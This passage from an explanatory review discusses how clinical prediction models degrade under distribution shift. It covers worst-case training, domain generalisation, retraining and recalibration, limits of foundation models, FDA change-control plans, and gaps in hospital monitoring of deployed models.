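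**Worst-case training.** Reweighting and label-shift correction fit a model to a shift that has already happened. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADAPT, a method meant to prepare a model for the next shift. ADAPT fits a separate model to each past year and to the current year, then forms weighted mixtures of these models and keeps those that still predict well on recent held-out cases. It treats the remaining mixtures as possible futures and chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across them. An approximation reduces this last step to a formula. The method needs only the old models' coefficients, not the old patients' records.

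Xiong and colleagues tested ADAPT on predicting suicide attempts within a year among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston. The table compares it with four other methods. One of them, the maximin method, also prepares for the worst case but doesn't check its mixtures against recent data. The second and third columns show how models from earlier years performed on patients from 2020, at Mass General Brigham and at Duke University's hospitals.

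| Method | AUROC, same year | AUROC, 2020 | AUROC, Duke 2020 | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 0.800 | 7.7% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 12.1% |
| TransGLM (borrows from similar years) | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.770 | 18.0% |
| Latest year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | 0.758 | over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 5.2% |

The last column shows how much AUROC an eight-year-old model loses relative to a new one built by the same method, as a share of the new model's AUROC above 0.5. If the new model has an AUROC of 0.85, a 7.7% loss lowers it to about 0.82. The maximin method lost the least, but mainly because its AUROC was low to begin with, and it had the lowest AUROC in every comparison. Slow decay is therefore not a reason to choose a model.

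ADAPT did best in all three AUROC columns, including at hospitals that supplied no training data. But its designers ran the comparison themselves and measured only AUROC. In Kopanitsa's hospital systems, calibration often worsened more than ranking, and a suicide-risk score that ranks patients correctly can still put far too many of them above a threshold. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that mixtures of past years may not prepare a model for something unprecedented, such as a new pandemic.

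**Domain generalisation** methods use data from several sites to learn what the sites have in common, in the hope that it will also hold at a new site. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared these methods under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced the benchmark DomainBed. On DomainBed's seven image collections, no method beat carefully done ordinary training by more than about one point on average. Part of the steady gains reported in earlier years had come from unequal tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings without looking at the new site.

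SWAD (2021), one of the more successful later methods, averages the model's parameters over many training steps instead of looking for common features. Other methods still look for common features. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (Zhang and Li, 2026) trained models on records from three hospitals and tested them on a fourth. While the model learns to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a second network is trained to identify the hospital from the model's internal features, and the model is penalised when that network succeeds. The model is also penalised if the best way to use the features differs between hospitals.

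At the fourth hospital, the AUROC was 0.842, against 0.819 for ordinary training. The method assumes that a hospital's habits affect what is in the record but not the patient's outcome, which is more plausible for the timing of blood tests than for the quality of treatment. The penalty for recognisable hospitals also has the weakness that Zhao and colleagues identified in matching features across places where the outcome's frequency differs. A gain of 2.3 points at a single unnamed hospital is encouraging but doesn't overturn DomainBed's result.

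Retraining makes the fewest assumptions about the form of the shift, and it can handle concept shift because it uses new labels. Xiong and colleagues found that an eight-year-old pooled model did clearly worse than one retrained with current data. But they also found that a model trained only on the latest year did worse than the pooled model, even on patients from that year, because one year contained too few cases.

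If only the calibration has drifted, a hospital can refit the intercept and slope and leave the rest of the model alone. Refitting estimates only two numbers, so it needs far fewer cases than full retraining, but it doesn't improve the ranking of patients. Local tuning of the sepsis model and on-road adaptation of the cars in Singapore also adjust an existing model instead of replacing it.

Retraining on new data can make a model worse. The new labels may reflect the old model's influence, as with the hospital alarm that prevented the outcomes it predicted. Guan, Bates and Zhou also warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model updated on new cases loses what it had learned about older ones. For example, it may lose the ability to recognize a rare disease that is absent from the latest data but could return next year.

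### Whether larger and more varied data remove the problem

Training on a second hospital's X-rays improved Zech and colleagues' results in Indiana, and a driving network trained on data from both Boston and Singapore did well in both cities. These results give some support to the popular view that a large enough model, trained on enough places and years, will meet few cases that are truly new.

But broader data is not enough when the right answer for the same patient differs between places. Suppose patients with the same chart have a 20% risk of sepsis under one hospital's definition and 40% under another's. A model trained on equal numbers from both will predict 30%, which is wrong at both. The model needs the hospital's definition as an input, and training it on another million charts without that information would leave the prediction at 30%.

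Foundation models, which first learn from large general collections and then adapt to particular tasks, are the main test of this view. Zhang and Li compared ordinary training with a version that first learned to fill in hidden parts of patients' records. The extra step did not help at the unseen hospital:

| Training | AUROC, familiar hospitals | AUROC, new hospital | Calibration error, new hospital |
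|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.055 |
| Pretrained on hidden parts of records | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.061 |
| With penalties for hospital differences | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.039 |

These models have about 40 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the largest ones. But tests of bigger models suggest the same thing. GPT-5 sometimes chose outdated medical guidelines, and SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model, drove much worse on routes with something unfamiliar. A longer history of web text also did not always help the language models that Thomas and colleagues trained.

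Large commercial models also add a new kind of instability, because the provider can change the model without the hospital doing anything. Guan, Bates and Zhou cite a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of this may be randomness in how the model generates answers, but a hospital can't assume that the model it tested is the same one it is using months later.

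None of these studies tests the newest models in a working hospital over several years, so a larger benefit may still appear. For now, the evidence supports using broad data to reduce covariate shift, but it doesn't support skipping local tests. Pretrained models may also be useful for monitoring. FAMOS used a pretrained model, RAD-DINO, to extract features from X-rays and calculated T² on those features.

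### What the FDA allows and asks for

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device may require a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which discourages frequent retraining. A law of December 2022 lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The agency's final guidance on AI devices, from December 2024, divides a plan into three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new submission.

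For example, a plan might let a company retrain a sepsis alarm every year if the new version passes a fixed set of tests. This is like accrediting a military retraining procedure instead of each new model. Such a plan makes correction faster when the maker foresaw the type of change, but it does not ensure that anybody notices when a correction is needed.

The FDA's position on measuring the performance of devices in use is less settled. It can order makers of certain higher-risk devices to carry out surveillance after sale, and in draft guidance from January 2025 it recommended that makers of AI devices plan how to monitor performance. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use, including how to detect drift, and sought examples of working methods. The request imposed no new duty to monitor.

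### Who does the monitoring

Hospitals often give nobody clear responsibility for monitoring and maintaining their models. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists and other specialists for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. Nearly all of them knew that models can deteriorate, but the researchers found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic hospitals that were building AI systems. Several professions help to install a model, and each can assume that another is monitoring it.

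People mostly discovered failures by chance. One interviewee had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. A chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was a yearly check.

Owens and colleagues blame the neglect of monitoring on incentives more than ignorance. Hospitals gain prestige from adopting new tools but little from maintaining old ones, and an institution may escape liability for harm it never knew about. The researchers chose interviewees for their expertise, so the study can't show what share of hospitals neglect monitoring. But these experts came largely from research institutions, and smaller hospitals with fewer specialists probably monitor their tools less.

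*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommend monitoring. The reviews showed little agreement on which measures to use, when to raise an alarm or what to do next, and they contained little evidence from systems in routine care. Some may draw on the same studies, so their agreement on monitoring may be weaker evidence than agreement among 25 independent reviews.

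Even researchers who study monitoring can fail to save the data they need. The FAMOS platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers collected the data from one of the two trusts too late, so they could report image and output monitoring only for the other trust.

Many hospitals would also see too few positive cases for a yearly check to be reliable. A hospital with 20 patients a day and a disease prevalence of 2% sees about 146 positive cases a year. Even if it labelled every one correctly, it would detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% only about half the time. Hospitals could pool their results, as FAMOS is designed to allow, but the average could then hide a problem at one hospital.
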